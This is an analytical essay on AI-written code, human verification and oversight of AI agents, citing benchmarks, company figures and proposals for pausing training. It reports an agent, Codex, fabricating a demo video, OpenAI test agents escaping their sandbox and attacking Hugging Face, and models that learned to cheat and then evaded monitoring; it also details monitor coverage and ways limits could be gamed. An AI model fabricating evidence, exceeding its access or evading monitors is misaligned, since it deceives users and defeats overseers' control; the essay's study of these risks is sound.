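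In *I still care about the code*, Böckeler (2025), who works at the consultancy Thoughtworks, makes a related objection that language models infer what the user wants, whereas a compiler turns structured input into repeatable, predictable output. She allows that developers might constrain a model until its output was almost always the same, but suspects that by then the input would no longer be ordinary language. Repeatability alone would not help much, since a model could write the same payment program every time and that program could still pay suppliers twice. A prompt that covered every case would be close to a program, and somebody would have to understand it.

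The comparison with expert staff is stronger, because managers do accept work that they could not do or follow. Willison (2026), in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, describes doing this as an engineering manager. If another team supplied a service for resizing images, he read its instructions and used it, and looked at the code only when something went wrong. But he also notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has no reputation to protect and can't answer for its work as a team can. The team also still understands its service and can explain it when something breaks. An agent that opens the payment program a year later may have only the code and the previous agent's notes, and Naur doubted that documents could pass on a program's theory.

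### Whether agents leave code harder to change

Most coding benchmarks give an agent a single task, so they can't show whether its code would be easy to extend. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 36 problems, which have 196 checkpoints in total. At each checkpoint, the agent gets a new requirement and must extend the code it has already written, without seeing the tests. In one problem, it writes a tool that searches Python files, then adds two more languages, then new kinds of search, then three further languages. An agent whose early code assumed every file was Python has a lot to rewrite.

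One of the two measures of quality is erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions with more than ten independent paths through them. Each function's complexity is its number of independent paths multiplied by the square root of its length in lines.

Suppose the payment program has ten small functions, each with 4 paths and 25 lines, and one large function with 20 paths and 100 lines. The small ones weigh 4 × 5 = 20 each, or 200 together. The large one weighs 20 × 10 = 200, so erosion is 50%. If an agent puts every new feature into the large function until it has 40 paths and 225 lines, that function weighs 600 and erosion reaches 75%. Anyone changing how the program handles a slow bank then has twice as many paths to search in that function.

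The other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match known wasteful patterns. Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models and compared their code with 473 open-source Python projects. Snorkel AI, which helped to fund the work, includes later models on its results page, *SlopCode Bench*.

| | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints with every test passed |
|---|---|---|---|
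| Open-source projects | 34% | 19% | |
| Average of the 15 models | 68% | 44% | |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 32% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5, told to avoid bad habits | 21% | 21% | 9.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra-high effort | 56% | 16% | 16.3% |

Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of the open-source projects' histories. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. No agent solved any problem completely, but that standard is strict because one early mistake can count against every later checkpoint. GPT-5.5 passed the core tests for the new requirement at about two thirds of checkpoints.

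The comparison with people's code is rough, because a new feature changes the averages of a small, new program far more than those of a large, established one. The basic prompt also asked agents only to solve the problem. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to avoid common bad habits, the erosion in its code fell below the open-source average, although it passed fewer checkpoints. Such prompts made agents' initial code cleaner but, with one exception, did not stop its quality from declining.

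It is less clear how much the decline matters if only agents will ever work on the code. From the first checkpoint to the last, the average cost more than doubled, and the share of checkpoints at which agents passed the core tests fell from 65% to 36%. This may be partly because later requirements were harder.

Evidence from real projects is more mixed. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 302,579 changes that five AI assistants had made to 6,299 public projects. Automatic code checkers, run before and after each change, found 484,366 new issues. About 89% were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but rarely break it. The assistants fixed slightly more code smells than they introduced. But they introduced more correctness errors than they fixed, and about one and a half times as many security issues as they fixed.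 The study didn't compare these changes with ones people made without AI, so it can't show whether AI was worse.

Liu and colleagues then checked each project's latest version and found that 22.7% of the issues were still there. If each new model cleared up what its predecessors had left, the oldest issues should be the least likely to survive. But 22.8% of issues more than nine months old remained, compared with 21.3% of those less than three months old. These figures don't refute Graham's account of what a diligent owner can do, because the projects' use of AI changed over that time and many owners may never have asked a newer model to look. They do show that debt doesn't disappear just because a better model exists.

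### Whether people can verify work they have not read

Willison (2026) wrote in August that the key skill in using coding agents is giving clear instructions and then confidently verifying that the agent has followed them. He added that reviewing every line was never the most effective way to check a change. This is sensible, because tests often find what readers miss. But someone must think to test the payment program with a slow bank, and people who know how such programs fail are more likely to think of it.

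The check also has to be independent of the agent. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes asking OpenAI's agent Codex in 2025 to find the change that had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, Codex chose a plausible change and produced a convincing video of the program working before the change and failing after it. Luu tried both versions by hand and found that Codex had fabricated the video in an artificial browser environment built to show a failure. Luu still thought Codex had saved a lot of time, since its next answer was correct, but anyone who had accepted the video would have repaired the wrong thing.

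Even good tests of behaviour reveal little about how easy a program will be to change, as Schluntz acknowledged. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports two scores for each model on a coding benchmark. GPT-5.5 produced working solutions to 56.8% of tasks, but only 15.9% when the solutions also had to meet standards of taste and design. Claude Fable 5 scored 46.5% and 29.1%. A firm that checked only whether the code worked would choose GPT-5.5, even though its engineers may like that model's code less. Opus 4.8 scored 25.0% on the stricter measure, so Fable 5's higher score suggests that models are getting better at design too.

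Böckeler weighs the risk of unread code by the impact of a failure, its probability, and the chance of noticing it in time. The online game Spawn shows how much the impact and the chance of noticing matter. Willison (2026) quotes its developer, Jacob Sansbury, whose agents change the live game at least once an hour and can undo a faulty change in 30 seconds. When Sansbury had GPT-6 Astra apply fixes from a security review, it switched off the insecure features, and everyone could see that the game had stopped working. A fault in a payment program, by contrast, may go unnoticed until a supplier complains, and undoing the change doesn't recover the money. Böckeler would still keep on top of at least the test code.

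### What happens to the debt if improvement stops

If models stop improving, the repairs that people expected from better models won't happen. Krouse (2025), in *Vibe code is legacy code*, says that programmers already call code that nobody understands "legacy code". Krouse, who works on the programming site Val Town, is happy to use vibe coding for prototypes and small personal tools, because unread code is a burden only if someone has to maintain it. He thinks the worst case is a large project that a non-programmer intends to keep. Its owner can only ask AI to fix whatever breaks, which Krouse compares to paying off one credit card with another.

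Leaving mistakes for later models to fix can work as long as models keep improving, because a stronger model may fix a weaker one's mistakes with less effort than they would otherwise take. Without a stronger model, the model that made the mistakes has to fix them, and most of the agents in SlopCodeBench made their own code worse as they extended it.

McKinney, who created the data-analysis library pandas, found that as two of his projects approached 100,000 lines, the agents that had written them began to struggle repeatedly with their own bloated code without making progress. He expects the work to break down somewhere in the next 100,000 or 200,000 lines, when every change has to deal with the tangled code that earlier agents created. At the software company Posit, he and his colleagues have seen agents struggle much more in codebases of over a million lines. McKinney argues that agents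 are very good at removing the complexity that tools and processes create, but that they also add more of it and can't reliably tell it from the complexity that the problem itself requires.

These are one developer's observations, and a large codebase alone doesn't make agents fail. Anthropic's *Q&A* with Spotify, a customer, says that AI writes 73% of the proposed changes at the company, which has 20 million lines of code. But engineers wrote much of that code before agents existed, and many of them still work there. McKinney doesn't count on a plateau and says that the problems he describes may look quaint in two years.

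Suppose progress stops after agents have written 300,000 lines of code for a firm where nobody has read them, and almost every change now breaks something. At 300 lines an hour, an engineer would need 1,000 hours, over half a working year, to read the code once, and reading it isn't the same as understanding it. The staff who might have learned the system by building it have spent years delegating that work to agents. Meanwhile, the firm still has to pay its suppliers and keep up with changes to its bank's rules. It put off understanding the code, and now neither people nor models can make up for that at a reasonable cost.

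A plateau would cause this only if the firm had let its code grow beyond what existing models can maintain, expecting a better model to arrive in time. Existing models would keep working, and they could still maintain the code they can maintain today. The plateau argument is therefore most safely read as a reason to limit how much a firm relies on models that don't exist yet.

A firm can also lose access to the model it relies on while models are still improving. In June 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 three days after its release, and users did not get it back until 1 July (Willison, 2026, *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*).

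Böckeler asks programmers to imagine being on call for an application, so that its failures will wake them at night, and to say when they would accept a change of 1,000 or 5,000 lines. This is her most practical question, and programmers can answer it without forecasting how models will improve. The person who finds thirty duplicate payments at six in the morning has to manage with the models and colleagues available that day, because Graham's next model, even if it is excellent, will arrive months too late to help.

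### Cases in which models repaired older code

The answer to Krouse is that newer models have been better at repairing code. Graham reports that each new model finds faults in his company's code that older ones missed. He gives no figures, so we can't tell how many faults remain or how often a repair causes a new one. Liu and colleagues describe a smaller case in which GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, wrote a command that could let an attacker run their own. A developer later removed the weakness with Copilot's help.

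Agents can also replace whole programs. Programmers long considered it a mistake to rewrite a working program from scratch. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar says rewrites are now good if there is a thorough set of tests. His team had Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, rewritten in the language Rust, and Anthropic began shipping Claude Code on the new version in June 2026. Bun is older than today's coding agents, so this is better evidence that rewrites have become practical than that agents can fix tangled code they wrote themselves.

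Shihipar favours rewrites because, he says, existing code is a specification, and perhaps the only copy, since nobody knows every branch of it. But an agent that treated the payment program as its specification would reproduce the duplicate payments. Everyone would recognise that fault once they saw it. An odd rule that pays one supplier ten days late is harder to judge, because it could be a mistake or part of a contract. If the code doesn't give the reason, no model can work out which it is from the code alone.

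A rewrite can also fall behind the original. In November 2026, Willison quoted Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the widely used data-transfer tool curl, on attempts to convert it to Rust. In a little over three weeks, agents turned 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust. Over the same period, Stenberg's project fixed about 200 bugs that none of the rewrites had fixed, and he asked whether the rewrites would keep up.

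There is therefore good evidence that models can repair faults they can recognise in the code, and programs with thorough tests, but little evidence that they can repair large programs that agents have written and nobody has read. A direct test would give newer models the degraded programs that older models produced in SlopCodeBench, but in that study every model extended only its own code. Later models have also made little progress on the benchmark itself. GPT-6 Astra passed 16.3% of the 196 checkpoints, three more checkpoints than GPT-5.5.

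### How one programmer stopped reading every line

Willison has recorded his own practice in more detail than most programmers have. In October 2025, he suspected that working well with agents meant developing an intuition for when not to review their code closely, and wrote that this "feels deeply uncomfortable" (Willison, 2025). Claude Opus 4.5, released the next month, was the first model he found usually right by default in Claude Code.

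By May 2026 he no longer reviewed every line that agents wrote, even for software that other people would use, and he felt guilty about it. He was confident that Claude Code would get routine features right, and it kept doing so. But he also saw the danger of what safety researchers call the normalization of deviance. Each time unread code turned out fine, he became a little more likely to trust an agent when he shouldn't.

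He also explained why reading had become hard to sustain. An agent can raise a programmer's output from 200 lines a day to 2,000, which would take nearly seven hours to read at 300 lines an hour. Schluntz's prediction about the bottleneck was accurate, at least for people who read everything.

In July, Willison asked the Claude Code team whether a person reviewed every line of their product. Cat Wu told him that a responsible engineer still checks all the most critical changes to the core, but that Claude alone now reviews many changes to the outer layers. The team took more than six months to get there, starting with human review of everything and dropping it for particular files once automated review was catching every issue in them. After an incident, the team adds the change that caused it to the tests for the automated reviewer. This is close to what Schluntz proposed a year earlier,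 but adds measured evidence about which code people can stop reading. In September the head of Claude Code, Boris Cherny, said that code written by Claude should meet a higher standard than code written by a person, and that without many automatic checks it can become a mess.

Willison's own experiments had gone further by October. An agent worked for over twelve hours on a database extension he had requested on a whim, and produced more code than he could feasibly review. He wasn't sure how valuable it was to own software he couldn't or wouldn't take the time to understand.

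By November, agents were preparing most of the changes to Willison's projects, each with a long and accurate description. In *Hide your slop PR descriptions* (Willison, 2026), he explains that he now collapses these descriptions beneath a short introduction that a person has approved, because he wants evidence that somebody has thought about the change. Later that month, in *Coding is solved—now what do we do?* (Willison, 2026), he said that the only engineering skill fading away was typing out the code. He said his other skills let him run agents so fast, and he found it hard to imagine someone with no technical involvement using agents to make software good enough for other people.

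## The argument that stronger systems need more human understanding

Other people expect the same rapid improvement and conclude that it will matter more for humans to understand both the work and the systems that do it. They argue that as models get better, people give them more work and more consequential work, while the remaining mistakes become rarer and therefore harder to notice. They add that a very capable system may also pursue something its users never intended, and can do more damage when it does.

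### Why rarer mistakes can cost more

Total harm could rise even though a better model makes fewer mistakes per task. For example, a firm might give its AI agents small jobs this year and many more jobs with higher stakes in two years.

| | This year | In two years |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that agents do | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Tasks with a mistake | 5% | 0.5% |
| Mistakes | 50 | 250 |
| Mistakes that staff catch in time | 80% | 50% |
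| Mistakes that get through | 10 | 125 |
| Average cost of each | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Total cost | $10,000 | $1.25 million |

The agents are ten times as reliable, but their mistakes cost the firm 125 times as much. If the firm had kept to 1,000 small jobs, the cost would have fallen to $2,500, even with staff catching only half the mistakes. The argument therefore holds only if delegation and stakes grow faster than mistakes disappear. The firm also gets fifty times as many tasks done, and might think that well worth the $1.25 million its mistakes cost.

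Delegation has grown quickly at some companies. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The stakes of the delegated work have also risen. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little more than some text about the problem. Claude found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours.

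There is less evidence that the remaining mistakes are harder to see. Anthropic's staff have corrected Claude or taken over from it less and less often for a year, even on the most open-ended tasks. The company takes this as evidence that the code works, which is probably mostly right. But automation bias may also have made staff worse at noticing mistakes, which would lead them to correct fewer.

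A more informative figure is Anthropic's estimate that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai before they reached users. Very good engineers had missed those bugs. The automated reviewer would also have missed the other two thirds.

### When agents do something nobody asked for

The duplicate payments came from an ordinary mistake. The safety argument also covers systems that work competently towards the wrong end.

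Gusev and Bernal Neira describe such a case, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. During internal cybersecurity tests, AI agents exploited a service they could reach from their closed test environments and got onto the internet. They then turned the service into an unauthorised message board. Independent investigators counted about 1,200 agents on the board over six days, and about 700 of them helped attack the working systems of Hugging Face, which stores and shares other developers' AI models and datasets. OpenAI called these "dangerous actions that no human directed".

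The agents were taking part in hacking tests, so we can't infer much from the incident about how often agents would misbehave in an accounts department. But it is strong evidence that large numbers of agents can coordinate on something their developer didn't want.

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) notes that the agents respected one boundary by not trying to manipulate people. But they took other actions that went against the spirit of values OpenAI had taught them in other settings. Pachocki sees this as a problem of generalisation. Developers can train a model only on a limited range of situations, and more capable models work in situations further from that range. Nobody has a satisfactory theory of which lessons will carry over, so developers have to watch what models do.

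### Understanding the work and understanding the model

An engineer can understand the payment program completely, and repair it, without knowing anything about the model that wrote it, because the finished code does the same thing whatever led the model to write it that way. A researcher who could prove that the model was honest would still not know why the program waits thirty seconds for the bank, because an honest model can guess wrong.

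The kind of understanding a firm needs depends on what the AI delivers. If it delivers a program that staff can read and test, they mainly need to understand the program. But if an agent pays the suppliers itself, and decides each night what to do about late invoices and slow banks, there is no fixed program to study. The firm then has to understand the model well enough to know how the agent will behave in cases that nobody has tried.

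In AI research, the finished product is a model, so the distinction nearly disappears. Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed". Developers repeat a simple optimisation step a vast number of times. Researchers can then find small mechanisms inside the result, much as neuroscientists do in a brain, but they can't fully describe how the whole works. Nobody can yet read a large model the way an engineer can read an inherited payment program.

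### Proposals to make progress wait for understanding

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed a way to tie further progress to this second kind of understanding. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage. Developers would agree on a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, and on a limit based on pretraining loss and other measurements. No company would cross the limit until researchers had reached the milestone. Developers would then set the next limit.

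Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a reasoning model's written steps for signs of misbehaviour. He expects new capabilities to appear when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and warns that developers may not be testing for them. OpenAI's newest models had a loss below 0.80. Loss would fall by another 0.10 in about eight months at the rate Cotra and colleagues estimated for 2026.

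Kaplan replied on 4 December. He shares the aim, and wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". In recursive self-improvement, AI systems design their own successors. He doubts that loss is the right limit to use, because it doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. A limit based on loss could therefore hold back a weaker model and let a stronger one through.

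According to Lorica's summary of the reply, a limit on pretraining would also give companies a reason to get more out of RL, which has alignment problems of its own, and they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. The Chinese commentary *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) connects Kaplan's warning about RL to research that Anthropic published in November 2025. In that research, models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring, even in situations unlike their training. The commentary reports that Kaplan wants limits to consider both a model's capability after all its training and its tendency to evade monitoring.

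Companies could also game a limit on loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every token containing a Z, so its loss is infinite on any text with a Z, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick at once, but they might need to read the training code and data to catch a subtler one.

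Larsen and colleagues also worry that, during the wait, researchers would keep discovering better methods that no company was using yet. Capability could then jump if somebody stole those methods or a company abandoned the limit. They think it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for later training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. They still support the proposal, provided a reasonable third party decides when a company has crossed the limit, because they would rather amend an imperfect standard than have none.

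These objections mostly concern how to measure capability, and better measurements could answer many of them. Defining the milestone is harder. Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, objects that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, and that nobody is likely to find out soon. A new monitor might pass all its developers' tests and still miss a kind of misbehaviour they hadn't imagined. Unless companies agree in advance what would count as enough understanding, commercial pressure could determine when the wait ends.

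Waiting for better understanding may also delay it. In his September essay, Pachocki pointed out that progress on alignment and monitoring has usually been intertwined with general progress in AI. Chain-of-thought monitoring, for instance, became possible only with reasoning models. He doubts that researchers can soon develop a theory of generalisation without help from more powerful AI, and he thinks the strongest reason to train smarter models quickly is to defend against dangerous ones. Still, he concluded that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

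### What Anthropic measured about its own oversight

In September 2026, Anthropic released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains the concern behind the first two measurements. Agents now delegate dozens of tasks to other agents, and they may gradually move from collaborating with people to making the more consequential decisions, such as what to research next.

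Anthropic sorted its research work into levels ranging from no AI involvement to work done entirely by AI. In August, 26% of the work was at the second-highest level, where Claude leads, and none was at the highest. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, more than 90% was at the level of collaboration or above. Claude did most of the work of producing this measure. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July records, had Claude investigate how people and AI had done them, and had a separate Claude model assign the levels.

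IT之家 also gives the figures on oversight. One monitor examines agents' actions before they happen and can block them. Another reviews conversations afterwards.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Agent decisions analysed for August | over 1 billion |
| Actions blocked in advance | about 0.002%, or one in 47,000 |
| Conversations flagged afterwards for a closer look | about 100,000 a week |
| Flagged conversations passed to people | about 50 a week |

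People therefore look at about one flagged conversation in 2,000. Suppose that 1% of the flagged conversations, or 1,000 a week, contained a serious problem. People would see 50 of those if the software ranked the conversations perfectly, but only one every two weeks, on average, if it ranked them at random. Automated monitors also miss some misbehaviour, and Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on monitors that read a model's reasoning.

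Fifty may still be enough. Most flags could be false alarms, and one careful reading can lead engineers to fix a problem that appears in thousands of conversations. But those readers need to understand both the work and the model very well to recognise a general problem from a tiny sample.

Anthropic plans to place independent evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk teams. That would make such figures easier to trust, especially if the evaluators can publish more than METR could. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's November report.

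### Whether machine checking can replace people

If AI systems become far better than people at a job, it may be hopeless to ask people to understand everything the systems do. A strong amateur can't supervise a chess champion by judging each move. On this view, insisting on human understanding only slows the work down, and people should build machines that check other machines.

The best support for this objection comes from mathematics. The invariant subspace problem, open for decades, concerns operators, which transform a space while preserving sums and multiples. When a globe spins, points on its axis stay on the axis, so the axis is an invariant subspace of that rotation. The question was whether every bounded operator on a separable complex Hilbert space of infinite dimension must keep some smaller closed part of the space within itself. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page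 paper, signed by Claude, that constructs a counterexample. According to a December 2026 post on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

A proof checker needs the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and it confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A sound checker will reject a false step whatever the model's reason for writing it, so the model's honesty doesn't matter. For a result like this one, nobody has to understand the model or even follow the proof to know that the theorem is true.

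Someone does have to understand the theorem. By the 1980s, mathematicians already had counterexamples on Banach spaces, a wider class that includes Hilbert spaces. If the formal statement had asked only for a counterexample on some Banach space, the checker would have accepted a proof of an old result. A mathematician can rule this out by reading a short statement, which is far easier than finding or following the proof, so the example favours the objection.

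The requirements for the payment program are harder to state. A company could ask for a proof that "for every invoice, the program sends a payment of the right amount". The program that pays suppliers twice meets this requirement, so the checker would approve it. As with ordinary tests, someone who knows how payments go wrong has to think to ask for exactly one payment per invoice.

A correct theorem can also leave people unsure what to do. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers of results by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to withstand quantum computers. The security of these methods depends on how hard it is to solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points, here in a very large number of dimensions. The Record (December 2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*,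 reports that one paper contains a new attack while the other three support the security of some lattice systems. The proofs are machine-checked.

The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. As the problem gets larger, the number of steps grows more slowly than an exponential but can grow faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. For instance, a hypothetical attack might take n^(log₂ n) steps on a problem of size n, which is about 10^19 steps when n is 256 and about 10^30 when n is 1,024. We can't tell from the growth rate alone how long each step takes, how large a quantum computer the attack needs, or whether it applies to the systems that people use.

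Governments and companies needed to know whether the attack broke ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US standards that depend on lattices. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, had to work that out. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) found that the attack doesn't break either standard but will probably improve. The panel advised people to keep moving to cryptography that can withstand quantum computers. On 3 December, the US standards agency NIST said it remained confident in its standards.

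A capable model might have reached the same conclusions. But a forecast that an attack will improve isn't a theorem, so a proof checker can't confirm it. People who relied on its forecast would have needed some other reason to trust the model, or enough knowledge of cryptography to judge its reasoning.

AI may also help people supervise systems that they can't follow unaided. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They tried to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power.

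That is an impressive result on a problem central to this argument. However, the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Nobody has comparable rules for judging whether a new model will behave well in every situation.

### Checking and fixing as the bottleneck

Machine checking is attractive partly because people in several fields can't keep up with what AI produces. One reason is that speeding up one part of a job doesn't speed up the rest. Suppose a programmer spends 60% of the working day writing code and 40% reviewing it. If AI makes the writing eight times as fast, the whole job becomes only 1 / (0.4 + 0.6/8), or about 2.1, times as fast. Even if writing took no time, the gain could not exceed 2.5 times. Programmers call this limit Amdahl's law. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of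 its own code*, Anthropic has already run into it, and human code review has become the constraint.

Scientists report something similar. For *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite the survey's finding that 46% of the scientists who saved time spent more than a quarter of that time checking the AI's output. For someone who saves seven hours a week, that is more than an hour and three quarters.

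Gusev and Bernal Neira would need months to review all their own agents' output. They point out that scientific publishing assumes an author has checked the work before an outside reviewer sees it. If the author can't keep up, the outside reviewer becomes the first person to check it.

In computer security, the delay is in fixing flaws after they have been checked. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding software flaws, a Claude model found more than ten thousand serious ones. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) describes a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck of Anthropic's public ledger of such flaws. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed, only about 4% of the total, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers.

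Some of the reports may have been recent, and maintainers may have repaired flaws without anyone updating the ledger. Many maintainers are volunteers, so they may lack time as much as understanding. But a careless repair can break software that other people depend on, and maintainers are the most likely to know what a change will affect.

These bottlenecks support both sides. They show that people who can judge the work are scarce and valuable, and also how much waiting for them delays it. Waiting is much easier to justify for a change that could expose millions of users than for one more untested hypothesis.

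### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

A company could keep experts who understand its systems and still let AI make the decisions. In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly over whether humanity as a whole should ever let AI make its decisions. Axios reported on 25 November, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei about handing life-critical decisions to AI.

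Sam Altman and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, publicly supported keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Pachocki had already written that OpenAI's challenge was to automate research in a way that "leaves the future in humanity's hands".

Anthropic responded that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will. He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

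Leaders at all three companies say publicly that they want people to stay in control. They may disagree more about where a task ends and governing begins. Amodei's distinction is clear for a car, whose passenger chooses the destination, but less clear for the research that Claude leads at Anthropic. A person supervises each piece of that research as a task, but together the pieces help determine what the next model will be able to do. If the people who approve the research can't judge it, they still have the formal right to decide, but they depend on Claude to explain what they are deciding.

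## How much understanding to keep when the trend is uncertain

Before a firm knows whether better models will arrive in time to repair its AI-made work, it has to decide how much of that work to understand. That decision depends partly on a forecast, but also on things the firm knows much better, such as how often a program changes and how much harm a mistake in it would do.

### How well people have predicted AI progress

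Recent forecasts of AI progress were mostly too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own. The general public underestimated progress the most, along with superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks a good rule would have been to expect whatever the leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months.

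Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 forecasters, many of them junior AI professionals who expected fast progress. Their median predictions were close on most benchmarks but far too low on revenue.

| | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 40% (the 421 forecasters) | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified score, end of 2025 | 88% (the 421 forecasters) | 80.9% |
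| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion (the 421 forecasters) | $30.4 billion |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

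Todd gives two reasons for guessing too low. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace of 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast a result halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% on a test is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. But Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

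Personal impressions were no more reliable. A programmer wrote in *AI from the perspective of a software developer, year-end 2025* (2025) that no model felt obviously smarter than those from April, and that Claude Opus 4.5 was perhaps a small step up. But METR measured Opus 4.5's time horizon at about three times that of o3, which came out that April.

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind mainly because of progress in mathematics, where models had gone from struggling with school competitions to solving famous open problems in about two years. Patel argues that AI research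 suits such models even better, because companies only need a method that works, whereas mathematicians also want new concepts.

One reader replied that he used AI at work every day and was not seeing anything like this. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel granted that models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. A forecast about AI research is therefore little help in predicting when a model will be able to take over a firm's tangled old software.

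Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects slower progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), which Patel hosted, Erdil gave a 10–20% chance that AI will cause an explosion in its own abilities within three years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, put it above 50%. They disagree mainly about how much improvements in AI could speed up AI research without more chips or new data, and neither forecasts a stall. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on the video-game store Steam.

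### Why past underestimates don't prove that growth will continue

The failed forecasts are not independent. Nearly all of them concern the same few years, and reasoning models helped progress exceed many of them at once. They are therefore limited evidence that people always underestimate AI, or that it is safe to bet on more progress than anyone expects. Forecasters also learn. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and a person who now adds a margin for faster progress to a corrected forecast may overshoot.

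Forecasters underestimate some technologies and overestimate others. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores a 2022 tournament with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. On four AI questions, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%. But both groups overestimated climate technology. The superforecasters predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts predicted 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Across all the questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend. That is a good reason to expect progress over the next year, but the formula can't predict a stall because it always extends the trend.

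In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI had been progressing at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. They later raised the estimate to 75%, but still expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, which would slow progress unless AI took over enough of the research.

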